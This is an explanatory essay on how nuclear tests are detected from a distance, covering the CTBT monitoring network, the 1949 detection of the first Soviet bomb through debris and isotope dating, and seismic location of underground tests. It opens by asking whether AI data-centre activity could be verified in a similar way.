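# Detecting nuclear activity from a distance, and whether AI activity can be detected the same way

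## What a nuclear explosion releases and who listens for it

Nuclear test detection uses distant instruments to establish that someone has set off a nuclear explosion. Governments have done it since 1949, when American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test, and an international organization in Vienna now does it around the clock. States are unlikely to rely on an agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) unless they can check that the others are keeping it, a problem that negotiators of nuclear test bans faced earlier.

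### Fission, yield and fission products

An atom's nucleus is a cluster of protons and neutrons. A few very heavy nuclei, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, readily split in two when they absorb a neutron, in a process called fission. Each fission releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei, and about 200 million electronvolts of energy, some twenty million times what one molecule of TNT releases. In a reactor, each fission causes on average just one more, while in a bomb the number of fissions grows at every step. If it doubled each time, a single fission would lead to about 1.5 × 10²³ after 77 steps. Each step lasts around a hundredth of a microsecond, so the reaction would be over in less than one microsecond. Hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from joining light nuclei, but they need a fission explosion to start that process.

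Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount. One kiloton, a thousand tonnes of TNT, is defined as 4.184 trillion joules. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts. About 180 million of these, or 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, come out at once, and the rest follows as the fragments decay. A kiloton therefore takes about 1.45 × 10²³ fissions, and that many uranium-235 nuclei weigh 57 grams. In *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the American government's manual on the subject, Glasstone and Dolan (1977) put the yields of the fission bombs of 1950 at some thousands of tons of TNT and those of the hydrogen bombs that followed at millions.

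Nearly all of the 57 grams remains after the explosion as fission products, the smaller nuclei formed when uranium or plutonium splits. Nuclei split in different ways, so the mixture contains several hundred radioactive isotopes. Iodine-131 loses half its atoms in eight days, barium-140 in thirteen days, and caesium-137 in thirty years. Most of the mixture cools into solid dust, but xenon and krypton remain gases and hardly react with anything. As a rule of thumb, the radioactivity falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. After two days it is about a hundredth of its level at one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth, which sensitive instruments can still measure. Chemical explosives leave no such mixture, although reactors make many of the same isotopes.

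### Where the energy and the debris go

The bomb's material reaches tens of millions of degrees, compared with a few thousand in a chemical explosion. At that temperature, the bomb first emits 70 to 80 percent of its energy as short-wavelength electromagnetic radiation, mostly X-rays, according to *Thermal Radiation and Its Effects*, a chapter of the same manual. The effects that follow depend on what surrounds the bomb.

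When a bomb explodes a few hundred metres above the ground, the air absorbs its X-rays within metres and becomes a fireball. The fireball gives off roughly a third of the yield as light and heat, which satellites can detect. About half the yield goes into a blast wave. These shares vary considerably with the yield and the place of the burst, according to a handbook on the Federation of American Scientists website. The blast wave weakens with distance into ordinary sound, and its lowest tones, called infrasound, are inaudible to people but can travel thousands of kilometres. Only the air pushes on the ground, so the seismic waves are weak for the size of the bomb. The explosion also releases gamma rays and neutrons, but at sea level air stops them within several kilometres, according to SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, so distant ground stations never receive them. The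 vaporized bomb rises with the fireball, condenses into fine particles and drifts away on the wind. If the fireball touches the ground, it sucks up soil, and much of the radioactivity falls close by. Far above the atmosphere, there is no air to form a fireball or blast wave, and the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons travel freely through space.

When a bomb explodes several hundred metres down in rock, the same X-rays vaporize and melt the surrounding stone and open a cavity. A shock wave crushes the rock beyond. Farther out, the rock springs back instead of breaking, and the motion travels on as seismic waves, much like those of a small earthquake. No light escapes, and very little sound does, apart from what the moving ground surface makes. Most fission products freeze into the molten rock at the bottom of the cavity, while xenon and krypton may seep up through cracks within hours or weeks,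 or may never reach the surface. An underground test therefore produces a strong seismic signal where a test above ground would produce a weak one, but it keeps most of the radioactive evidence in the rock. Water carries sound so well that hydrophones can pick up an underwater explosion on the other side of an ocean.

### The vocabulary of detection

Specialists use six terms to describe how they get from an instrument reading to an accusation, and a dog barking at night can illustrate them. The bark is a *signature*, a physical trace of an activity that an outside observer can measure. Foxes, traffic and a neighbour's television are part of the *background*, which is everything else that produces a similar trace. *Detection* is establishing that something happened, as when a woman lying awake becomes sure that some animal made a noise. *Identification* is working out that it was a dog and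 not a fox, and *attribution* is working out that it was the dog from number twelve. Her *detection threshold* is the faintest bark she would catch with a stated reliability, say nine times in ten.

The smallest explosion a seismometer can detect depends on background noise as well as the instrument's sensitivity. A seismometer near a busy coast can detect weaker signals when its surroundings are quiet. States can help reduce this background by reporting their mining blasts. The *Overview of the verification regime*, from the CTBTO in Vienna, describes a voluntary arrangement under which states report any chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more, so that nobody mistakes it for a nuclear test. Analysts can also be certain that an explosion happened without knowing who caused it.

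### Two treaties

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the first broad test ban in Moscow on 5 August 1963. Under the text in NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963), the parties may not test in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, but may test underground if no radioactive debris spreads beyond their own borders. All three continued to test underground. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Roughly three quarters of all tests since 1945 have been underground. The treaty set up no body to check compliance, so each state relied on its own instruments.

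The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature on 24 September 1996, ended the exception for underground tests. In the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), Article I bars each party from "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and specifies no location or minimum yield. The treaty also provides for a worldwide monitoring network, a data centre, a procedure for one state to ask another to explain a suspicious event, and, as a last resort, on-site inspection.

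Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. It can take effect only after ratification by all 44 states it names, which took part in the 1996 negotiations and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with power or research reactors (CTBTO, 2023). The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* lists the nine currently holding it up. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

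The treaty's totals look far better than the list of nine. Tonga signed and ratified on 7 July 2026, bringing the treaty to 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). The 179 exclude Russia, which remains a signatory. In October 2023, Robert Floyd, the organization's head, counted 178 ratifications, including Russia's (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2023). Russia withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023, a date confirmed in the United Nations' formal notice, *Russian Federation* (2023). This reduced the count to 177, and the ratifications by Papua New Guinea in March 2024, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and by Tonga raised it to 179.

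States have almost stopped testing nuclear weapons. *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time", 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts about 2,000 tests before the treaty and a little over ten since. It also reports that on 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States, which last tested in 1992, intended to resume testing because Russia and China were supposedly doing so in secret. Both countries deny this. The treaty therefore already has to supply evidence in a live dispute, even though it has no legal force.

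### The monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is formally a preparatory commission, which the signatories set up in November 1996 to build the systems the treaty needs before it takes effect. Its International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 337 facilities in 89 countries, of which 321 are stations and 16 are laboratories. These planned numbers come from the treaty's protocol. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the facilities that had been certified as meeting the technical specifications and operating as required.

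| Facilities | What they measure | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Ground waves; data sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | Ground waves; data sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive dust, and at 40 of them radioactive gas | 80 | 73 |
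| Radionuclide laboratories | Samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The number of certified facilities was still 307 in July 2026, or 91 percent of the planned network. Only 26 of the 40 systems for detecting radioactive gas are certified, although gas is the most likely radioactive evidence of an underground test. Certified stations can also stop working. In 2025 CTBTO staff made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had gone offline or were about to, and the northern part of the hydroacoustic station at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, was waiting for a ship to repair its cable. Host countries pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations, which several poorer ones have found hard. Political disputes have disrupted the network less than one might expect. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in November 2023, but it finished the last of its 32 facilities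 the next month and still sends the data.

The network's designers wanted it to detect an explosion of 1,000 tonnes anywhere on Earth. In a November 2026 Kommersant interview with Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* ("It worries me when states contemplate a return to nuclear testing"), Floyd put the present threshold at 500 tonnes, a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. That figure calls for some caution because it comes from the network's operator and a tester can hide a larger explosion by muffling it. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Floyd expects the network to become more sensitive but thinks it will never register yields close to zero, so confidence that no one is testing at those yields has to come from inspections and explanations. Those become available only when the treaty enters into force.

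### From the stations to the capitals

The stations send their readings by satellite, mobile network, internet or land line to the International Data Centre at the organization's headquarters in Vienna. An electronic seal in the data stream and tamper detectors on the equipment guard against forgery, which matters because the country hosting a station may be the one under suspicion. Traffic in both directions averaged 36 gigabytes a day in 2025.

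The CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes how software searches each station's record for signals and matches those from different stations that came from the same event. One hour after the event, the centre sends member states an automatic list of events based on data from the primary seismic and the hydroacoustic stations. A second list at four hours adds auxiliary seismic and infrasound data, and a third at six hours adds data that arrived later. Analysts then correct the results by hand and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. For North Korea's declared tests, states had the location, time, depth and magnitude within two hours.

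Radioactive evidence comes later because wind may take days or weeks to carry debris to a station, and sampling, measurement and processing take at least two more days. Seismic and sound records show where and when something happened, and often whether it was natural, but they do not reliably distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Radioactive xenon or dust can point to a nuclear origin but does not show where the explosion happened, so analysts run weather models backwards to find where the air came from.

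The centre's staff may screen events, marking those that look like earthquakes or other harmless causes and scoring how well each one fits, but they may not announce that a state has tested a bomb. The protocol in the CTBTO edition provides all the centre's products "without prejudice to final judgements" about the nature of an event, and leaves those judgements to the states. Every signatory has a right to all the raw data as well as the analysis, and more than 100 national data centres and tsunami warning centres are connected to the network. A small country can therefore check a great power's claim against the same records. But no neutral body decides what happened, so two governments can publicly disagree about the same event.

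### The comparison with AI

AI work happens in data centers, buildings full of computers that turn electricity into heat. A data center that draws 100 megawatts uses as much energy in under twelve hours as a one-kiloton nuclear explosion releases in less than a microsecond. The explosion shakes the ground or the air across continents and leaves isotopes that no chemical explosion can make. The data center releases its energy steadily as warm air or water, as factories and power stations also do. Can an outsider still use what it gives off to establish that the site exists, what its computers are doing and who runs it, and how small would a site have to be to escape notice?

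## Debris in the air and the Soviet test of 1949

At seven in the morning on 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on a tower at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. Wikipedia's *RDS-1* gives the yield as 22 kilotons. The Soviet government did not announce the test. President Truman did so twenty-five days later, based on radioactive dust that American aircraft and rainwater tanks had collected thousands of kilometres away. Enough of the original papers are now public to follow the case from the first reading to the announcement.

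### Setting up a watch

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of America's nuclear programme, wanted to know what the armed forces were doing to detect foreign nuclear tests and learned that they were doing nothing. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, could hardly believe it when Strauss told him, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. Strauss thought that continuously monitoring radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to detect such a test.

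Others had raised the matter before him. Northrup and Rock, two scientists from the detection programme, published an account of it in the CIA's classified journal in 1966. Their account begins in September 1946, when the head of the CIA's forerunner wrote to General Leslie Groves about monitoring the atmosphere for foreign explosions. Groves had run the wartime bomb project, which had sampled the air over Germany for traces of a reactor. He thought the instruments were practicable but needed development. No one had orders to do the work until 16 September 1947, when General Eisenhower, the Army's Chief of Staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. His order provided no money and set no priority.

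Historians usually call the office that took on the job by its later name, AFOAT-1, but they disagree about when it began. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, a 1996 account by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, three scientists from the Navy's side of the programme, gives December 1947, while Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]*, gives August 1948. The Air Force, by then a separate service, appointed a general to organize the work in December 1947, and his staff began routine monitoring under the new name the following August.

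### The trials of 1948

The United States planned three test explosions, called Operation Sandstone, at Eniwetok in the Marshall Islands in April and May 1948. The new staff had only a few weeks to add a detection experiment. In December 1947 a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, had expressed "grave doubts" that suitable instruments existed or could exist. Oppenheimer believed that a bomb exploding high in the air would leave particles too few and too small to catch. According to Invention & Technology, Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small Boston instrument company, worked on the problem for most of a night in March 1948 and concluded that the vaporized bomb would condense into larger grains as it cooled.

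The U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948) compares the methods that the services tried. Acoustic instruments picked up the explosions, of roughly 20 to 50 kilotons, at ranges of 1,600 to 2,700 kilometres. Seismographs recorded them only within about 800 kilometres, and the waves' speed showed that they had travelled through the sea. The staff expected seismographs to work better for underground or underwater explosions, but knew of no way to tell these from small earthquakes. Radiation counters on the ground detected the passing cloud up to about 1,000 kilometres away, beyond which too little debris reached the surface.

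Filters on aircraft worked best. The aircraft forced a great volume of air through a sheet of paper, which concentrated the debris on it. This made the method about a thousand times more sensitive than a counter standing in the open, which measures only the radiation around it. The filters also gave chemists a sample, and the Air Force concluded that only chemical study of collected debris could provide "unquestioned proof" of an atomic explosion.

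A box under the rear fuselage of a B-29 bomber held two sheets of filter paper, each 20 by 46 centimetres. About 13 cubic metres of air a minute passed through each sheet, or some 2,300 cubic metres in a three-hour exposure. The paper caught about 85 percent of the radioactive particles. Crews followed the cloud from the first explosion as far as Tripoli, halfway round the world. Under the microscope, nearly all the particles that Tracerlab isolated were tiny spheres, as one would expect of droplets that had condensed and frozen. They were largely iron, probably from the steel towers that had held the bombs.

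The U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam, Volume II* (1948) also lists problems with the filters. Two filter sheets in the same box sometimes differed tenfold in activity because air flowed unevenly through the two sides. Aircraft that had crossed a fresh cloud carried debris on their skins and later shed it onto their filters. Some sheets were radioactive although no bomb debris could have reached them. The report therefore qualified its favourable verdict. Filtering had worked when the crews knew the time and place of the explosion in advance, the cloud had risen high enough, and enough aircraft were in the right places with good weather reports. Crews watching for a Soviet test could not count on knowing the time and place, and weather reports over the oceans were sparse.

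### Routine flights and false alarms

By April 1949 two aircraft a day were flying from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska, one to the North Pole and back and the other to Japan. Planners chose these routes because winds in the middle latitudes blow mostly from west to east, so dust from a Soviet test would probably drift over the North Pacific and cross the line that the aircraft patrolled. The crews did not know the real purpose of their flights. Every three hours they depressurized the cabin to replace the paper in the sampler.

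The Navy had a cheaper method. Early in 1948 its physicists in Washington noticed that a radiation detector on their roof gave higher readings when it rained, because raindrops wash radioactive particles out of the air. A Navy chemist, Luther Lockhart, visited the city's reservoir and learned that its operators cleared mud from drinking water by adding aluminium sulphate, which forms flakes that trap fine particles and sink. The same treatment could concentrate radioactive material about ten million times.

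Lockhart tried the method on rainwater stored in cisterns in the Virgin Islands. From 2,500 gallons he got 5 gallons of sludge, in which his colleagues found yttrium and cerium isotopes in the proportions they expected from the Sandstone tests. A colleague treated pond water from Alaska in July 1948 and found no fission products, so the Navy concluded that no Soviet bomb had exploded in the air in the previous several years. By April 1949 the Navy had clean aluminium roofs of about 93 square metres each, draining into tanks at Kodiak, Alaska, and in Washington. Friedman and colleagues recall asking for $80,000 to build a network of these stations, while AFOAT-1 wanted $32 million for its filter flights.

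After the 1948 trials, AFOAT-1 set the alarm level for aircraft filters at 100 counts a minute, where a count is one particle of radiation registered by the instrument. With more experience, it lowered the level to 50 on 1 August 1949, four weeks before the Soviet test. This level was a detection threshold, as described in the previous section, and lowering it meant more false alarms. By the end of August the system had raised 111 alerts, all of them harmless. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the case, attributes them to natural events such as earthquakes. Northrup and Rock add volcanoes, ordinary swings in background radioactivity and, for a while, aircraft still carrying contamination from Eniwetok.

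Repeated counting can usually separate natural activity from bomb debris, because the natural activity fades faster. Much of the natural activity on a filter comes from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of soil and decays into atoms that stick to dust. Most of these atoms lose half their activity in about half an hour, and the slowest of the common ones, lead-212, takes under eleven hours. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, fission products five days old lose only about 1 percent an hour. In 1948 technicians counted nearly all their sheets just once, often within a few hours of exposure, so they could not apply this test afterwards. In 1949 the station in Alaska counted suspicious sheets repeatedly.

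### Alert 112

On Saturday 3 September 1949 a weather B-29 flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson. A filter exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet (about 5,500 metres) gave 85 counts a minute, 35 above the new alarm level. A companion sheet gave 153. The report reached AFOAT-1's centre in Washington that evening.

It was Labor Day weekend, and the paper would need three days to reach Tracerlab's California laboratory by ordinary flights. Meanwhile, the Alaskan station kept sending in counts. As staff in Washington plotted the results, they became more certain that the activity came from fresh fission products, but they still doubted that a bomb had made them. A chart left over from Friday's intelligence briefing listed 1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely.

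AFOAT-1 sent out extra flights to learn whether the first aircraft had flown through the front or the tail of a radioactive cloud. A sample taken two days after the first measured twenty times the alarm level. Between 3 and 16 September, 92 special flights sampled the air from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. They collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute.

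With the President's permission, Washington warned London that the cloud would pass north of Scotland, and British aircraft found it. Britain's next routine sampling flight was not due until 14 September and, in Burr's judgement, could have missed important evidence. The Navy's rain detector at Kodiak also responded strongly between 6 and 12 September, and the air monitor in Washington responded on 10 September. The Air Force sent the Navy chemists one of its own filters, which gave a few counts a minute. The chemists set it aside because their Kodiak rainwater was giving tens of thousands.

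On 9 September the President received the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), a memorandum from the agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter. It listed an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, and gases from the American plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State as possible causes of the radioactivity. *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) reports that the memorandum also listed waste or an accident at a Soviet atomic plant. The radioactivity had clearly been detected, but chemists still had to identify its source.

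### How debris is dated

A volcano is easy to rule out because it does not produce fresh fission products. A reactor does, so to identify a bomb, chemists have to show that the fissions all took place at one moment. They use the fact that fission creates isotopes in known proportions, which then decay at different rates. The ratio between two of them therefore changes with time at a rate that weather does not affect.

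Take barium-140, which has a half-life of 12.8 days, and zirconium-95, with a half-life of 64 days. After ten days 58 percent of the barium and 90 percent of the zirconium remain, so their ratio has fallen to 58/90, or about 65 percent of its starting value. In general, if R₀ is the ratio at the explosion and R the ratio measured later, the time since the explosion is

t = ln(R₀/R) / (λ₁ − λ₂),

where each λ is 0.693 divided by the half-life of the isotope, the shorter-lived one first. For this pair the difference is 0.0433 per day. A chemist who finds that the ratio is 65 percent of R₀ divides 0.433 by 0.0433 and gets ten days. The total amount of debris on the filter drops out of the calculation, so it does not matter how thinly the wind has spread the cloud.

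With this pair, a 5 percent error in the ratio shifts the estimated date by more than a day. A shorter-lived isotope gives a more precise date. Molybdenum-99, with a half-life of 2.75 days, decays so much faster than zirconium-95 that the same error shifts the date by only about five hours. But only 8 percent of it is left after ten days, which is one reason AFOAT-1 needed samples quickly.

The starting ratio is also uncertain. A hundred fissions of uranium-235 make about 6.2 atoms of barium-140 and 6.5 of zirconium-95, while a hundred of plutonium-239 make about 5.4 and 4.8. A chemist who assumed the wrong bomb material would misdate the explosion by more than three days. Because barium-140 begins as xenon gas, it condenses onto grains later than zirconium does, and the dust may not contain the two in their original proportions.

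Tracerlab guarded against such errors by dating several isotopes, including molybdenum, cerium, barium and zirconium, and checking that their "radioactive birthdays" agreed. This check also distinguishes a bomb from a reactor. A bomb's isotopes all form within a microsecond, so they give the same age. In a reactor that has run for many months, the short-lived isotopes decay as fast as fission replaces them, while zirconium-95 continues to build up for far longer. Fresh debris from such a reactor would contain only about a fifth as much barium, relative to zirconium, as debris from a bomb. The ratio of barium to zirconium would give an age of 37 days, while the ratio of molybdenum to zirconium would give 13 days.

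The 1949 isotopes agreed, and the laboratories arrived at these dates:

| Who made the estimate | Evidence | Date of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Fission products on filters | Probably within the previous month |
| Navy laboratory | Isotope ratios in rainwater | Probably not before 24 August |
| Weather Bureau | Winds traced back from the samples | 27 to 29 August |
| AFOAT-1, 19 September | All the evidence to that date | 27 to 30 August |
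| Tracerlab | Isotope ratios on filters | 29 August, midnight GMT |
| Actual time | | 29 August, 1 a.m. GMT |

Tracerlab's estimate of the time of the explosion was off by one hour, according to Invention & Technology, though that precision was probably partly luck. To fix the time to within an hour, a chemist would have to measure the barium ratio to within 0.2 percent or the molybdenum ratio to within 1 percent. AFOAT-1, which had Tracerlab's results, claimed only a range of four days. Two years later, preliminary analysis of the second Soviet test got the date wrong by a day and missed the uranium-235 in the bomb, according to Burr's collection on the detection system. It is fair to conclude from the 1949 test that chemists could date an explosion to within a few days, using dust less than three weeks old.

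The debris also revealed part of the bomb's design. The chemists found neptunium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, and concluded that the bomb contained ordinary uranium. The Navy separated a trace of plutonium from the Kodiak rain that gave only about ten counts a minute. AFOAT-1 described the device as a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell around its core, much like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Later analysis showed that the mixture of plutonium isotopes came from an explosion and not from a reactor accident, the last serious alternative explanation.

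### From a date to a place

The investigators could use chemistry to date the explosion but not to locate it. To find the location, the Weather Bureau started from each point where an aircraft had met the cloud and used records of high-altitude winds to trace the air's path back day by day. The date showed roughly where on that path the explosion happened.

The B-29 picked up its first dust over the sea east of the Kamchatka peninsula, about 5,500 kilometres from Semipalatinsk. The cloud had travelled that distance in a little over five days, at an average of about 45 kilometres an hour, so an error of one day in the date of the test would move the estimated source by some 1,100 kilometres. Errors in the wind estimates add to this, especially over regions with few weather stations. The trials had also shown that a cloud can spread into thin horizontal layers, which winds at different heights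 can carry apart.

From the winds, the expert panel that reviewed the case could only place the explosion over Asia between the 35th and 170th meridians east. This range runs roughly from the longitude of Moscow to the far side of Kamchatka and includes China and India. The panel attributed the explosion to the Soviet Union because it also knew that no other country in the region could have built a plutonium bomb.

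Sound or ground waves could have narrowed the search, but analysts at first found no sign of an explosion in the Soviet Union in the Army's acoustic records or the Coast and Geodetic Survey's seismic records. The 1948 Sandstone trials had already suggested why such a test would be hard to detect. A burst on a tower shakes the ground only weakly, and even American bases in Japan and Germany were nearly 5,000 kilometres from Semipalatinsk, almost twice the greatest distance at which instruments had detected sound from Sandstone.

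After the announcement, a closer search of the acoustic records found weak signals at two stations. Northrup and Rock write that these signals fixed the site at Semipalatinsk, the time at 1 a.m. GMT and the yield at about 20 kilotons. But Burr notes in his collection on the detection system that the acoustic analysis had rated Semipalatinsk less probable than other areas. If so, Northrup and Rock's later account may make the acoustic evidence look more decisive than it was, since analysts can more easily find a signal in a faint record when they already know what happened. The acoustic network located the second Soviet test, in 1951, more accurately, with coordinates very close to the test site.

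### The announcement and the failed forecast

Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the war, chaired the review panel, and Oppenheimer, the former doubter, was a member. The panel compared the results from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British and considered other explanations. On 20 September it told the Air Force that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

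Officials met on 23 September to settle the wording of a statement. Some wanted to wait a few days for fuller chemical results. During the meeting, Stephen Early took a telephone call and told the others that a rumour of the test would be public within an hour. Truman immediately announced that the government had evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks". He gave no exact date and did not explain how the government knew. The Soviet Union did not admit to the test but implied that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

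The announcement contradicted a forecast that American intelligence had repeated for more than a year. In July 1948 Hillenkoetter told Truman that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 and most probable in mid-1953. Intelligence agencies reached the same conclusion in July 1949, six weeks before the test. CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date in a paper on 20 September, the day Bush's panel reported.

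Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the forecast was off by only a few months. His claim makes some sense if one counts from the earliest date in the forecast, which was about ten months after the Soviet test. But the test came almost four years before the date that analysts had called most probable. Senator Eugene Millikin called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate".

Soviet secrecy was part of the problem, but Burr also finds that the CIA's analysts had neglected scientific intelligence. They had overlooked their own agency's reports that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were making distilled calcium, a metal used in producing uranium. Soviet spies in the American bomb project had also saved their country a year or two of work.

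The filters could have corrected the forecast only after a bomb went off, when the Soviet Union already had its weapon. Their advantage was that they did not depend on anyone's opinion about when that would happen. The staff in Washington believed the forecast and doubted their own readings because of it, but further decay measurements removed their doubts.

### How much was luck

The Americans seem to have been lucky that the bomb exploded on a tower. Such an explosion vaporizes the tower and some soil, which helps form grains that a filter can catch. The practice explosions in 1948 had all taken place on towers too, and Oppenheimer had worried most about a burst high in the air. In October 1951, however, the Americans also detected a bomb that the Soviet Union dropped from an aircraft, which suggests that height mattered less than he feared.

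The size of the explosion left less margin for detection. The more radioactive of the first two sheets gave 153 counts a minute, about three times the alarm level of 50. If the same winds had carried debris from a bomb a third as powerful, roughly 7 kilotons, that sheet would barely have reached the alarm level. Under the old level of 100, the other sheet, which gave 85, would not have raised the alarm, but the first still would have. A smaller test might well have been detected later, since other aircraft soon flew through much denser parts of the cloud, but many of those aircraft were flying because of the first alert.

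The winds blew roughly as planners had expected, and two other methods made detection less dependent on any one aircraft. The Navy's instruments in Alaska and Washington responded within two weeks of the explosion. Their operators had standing orders to treat the rainwater whenever the air readings rose, so they would probably have found the debris without the Air Force. The rainwater method required rain at the right place and time. Friedman and colleagues say that it always fell when needed in the years they ran the stations, but two stations could not have relied on this forever.

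When the Soviet Union tested in 1949, the flights had run on a regular schedule and the rain stations had been ready for only about five months. A test in 1948 might still have left traces in ponds and cisterns, but nobody would have been taking the daily samples used to date the 1949 test.

The programme also nearly lost its funding just as it succeeded. AFOAT-1 had asked for $30 million for its first full year of research and received $6 million. In September 1949 a Defense Department panel recommended cutting the next year's budget to less than the office had already committed, and by 16 September the department had ordered a halt to further spending. AFOAT-1 was then holding hundreds of radioactive samples, and its staff persuaded the chairman of the research board to withdraw the order. If the Soviet test had come a few months later, the monitoring might have been much weaker. The discovery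 brought in the funds for a full network of filters, acoustic stations and seismographs. The Soviet Union soon learned from its spy at the British embassy in Washington how the Americans had detected the test, but it could not stop debris from crossing its borders as long as it tested in the open air.

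## Waves in the ground

After the 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, aircraft found little debris to collect, and detecting tests fell mainly to seismologists, who record how the ground moves. From those records they have to work out where a tremor began, how large it was and whether an earthquake could have caused it. All three are harder to determine for smaller explosions.

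### How an explosion shakes the ground

Beyond the zone that the shock wave crushes, the rock moves outward slightly and springs back. This push spreads as a compressional wave, called a P-wave, for "primary", because it arrives first. The rock in its path moves back and forth along the direction the wave is moving, as air does when it carries sound. P-waves travel at about 6 kilometres a second in the hard rock of the crust and about 8 in the mantle below.

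In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. This sends out strong shear waves, or S-waves, which move the rock at right angles to the direction the wave travels and go about 60 percent as fast as P-waves. An explosion pushes equally in all directions, so in uniform rock it would make no S-waves. Real explosions make some, because rock is cracked and uneven and because part of the P-wave turns into S-waves when it bounces off the Earth's surface. P-waves and S-waves both travel through the Earth's interior, so seismologists call them body waves. Surface waves travel along the ground, and each swing takes about 20 seconds. Shallow earthquakes make much stronger surface waves than explosions do.

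The seismic waves a station records depend on its distance from the explosion. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a report by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, separates distant stations from regional ones at 1,600 kilometres. Beyond that distance, stations record waves that have travelled through the deep Earth. These waves hardly weaken between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres, so the United States could monitor the Soviet Union from outside its borders. Closer stations record regional waves, which stay in the crust and the top of the mantle. Regional waves are stronger and contain higher frequencies, but they are harder to interpret because the rock near the surface varies from place to place.

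Small tests often show up only in regional waves. The Soviet Union carried out 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk between 1961 and 1989, and Western seismologists recognized most of them from recordings made far away. When archives in Central Asia opened after the country broke up, researchers found 26 tests that no one outside it had detected, most of them below one kiloton, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002).

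### From arrival times to a place

S-waves fall further behind P-waves the farther they travel. When P-waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and S-waves at 4.8, the gap grows by one second every 12 kilometres. A station that records the S-wave 100 seconds after the P-wave is therefore about 1,200 kilometres from the source, which must lie on a circle of that radius around the station. Circles around two more stations narrow it down to a single point.

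The P-wave is often the only readable wave from a weak event, so seismologists usually work from P-wave arrival times at many stations. From these they calculate four unknowns, the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time. A computer starts from a guess, calculates when the wave should have reached each station, and adjusts the guess until the calculated times match the actual times as closely as possible. Three stations can be enough if the analyst assumes that the source was near the surface.

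Seismologists can locate an event only to within a patch of ground, whose size depends mostly on how well they can pick out the start of a weak wave and how well they know the rock it crossed. For a wave travelling at 8 kilometres a second, a timing error of one second amounts to 8 kilometres. The test-ban treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 18 kilometres in radius, so an error of little more than two seconds can put the true site outside the inspection area. To reduce such errors, seismologists record events whose positions they already know and correct their travel-time estimates to match. By 2012 they had models of Eurasia that could place small events within an area of 1,000 square kilometres or less, according to the National Research Council.

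Before they can locate an event, they have to decide which signals came from it. A good station may record hundreds of signals a day from different sources. The prototype of the Vienna data centre, which operated near Washington until 2000, could not match 40 percent or more of its detections to any event. Most of the unmatched detections came from tremors too weak for three stations to record.

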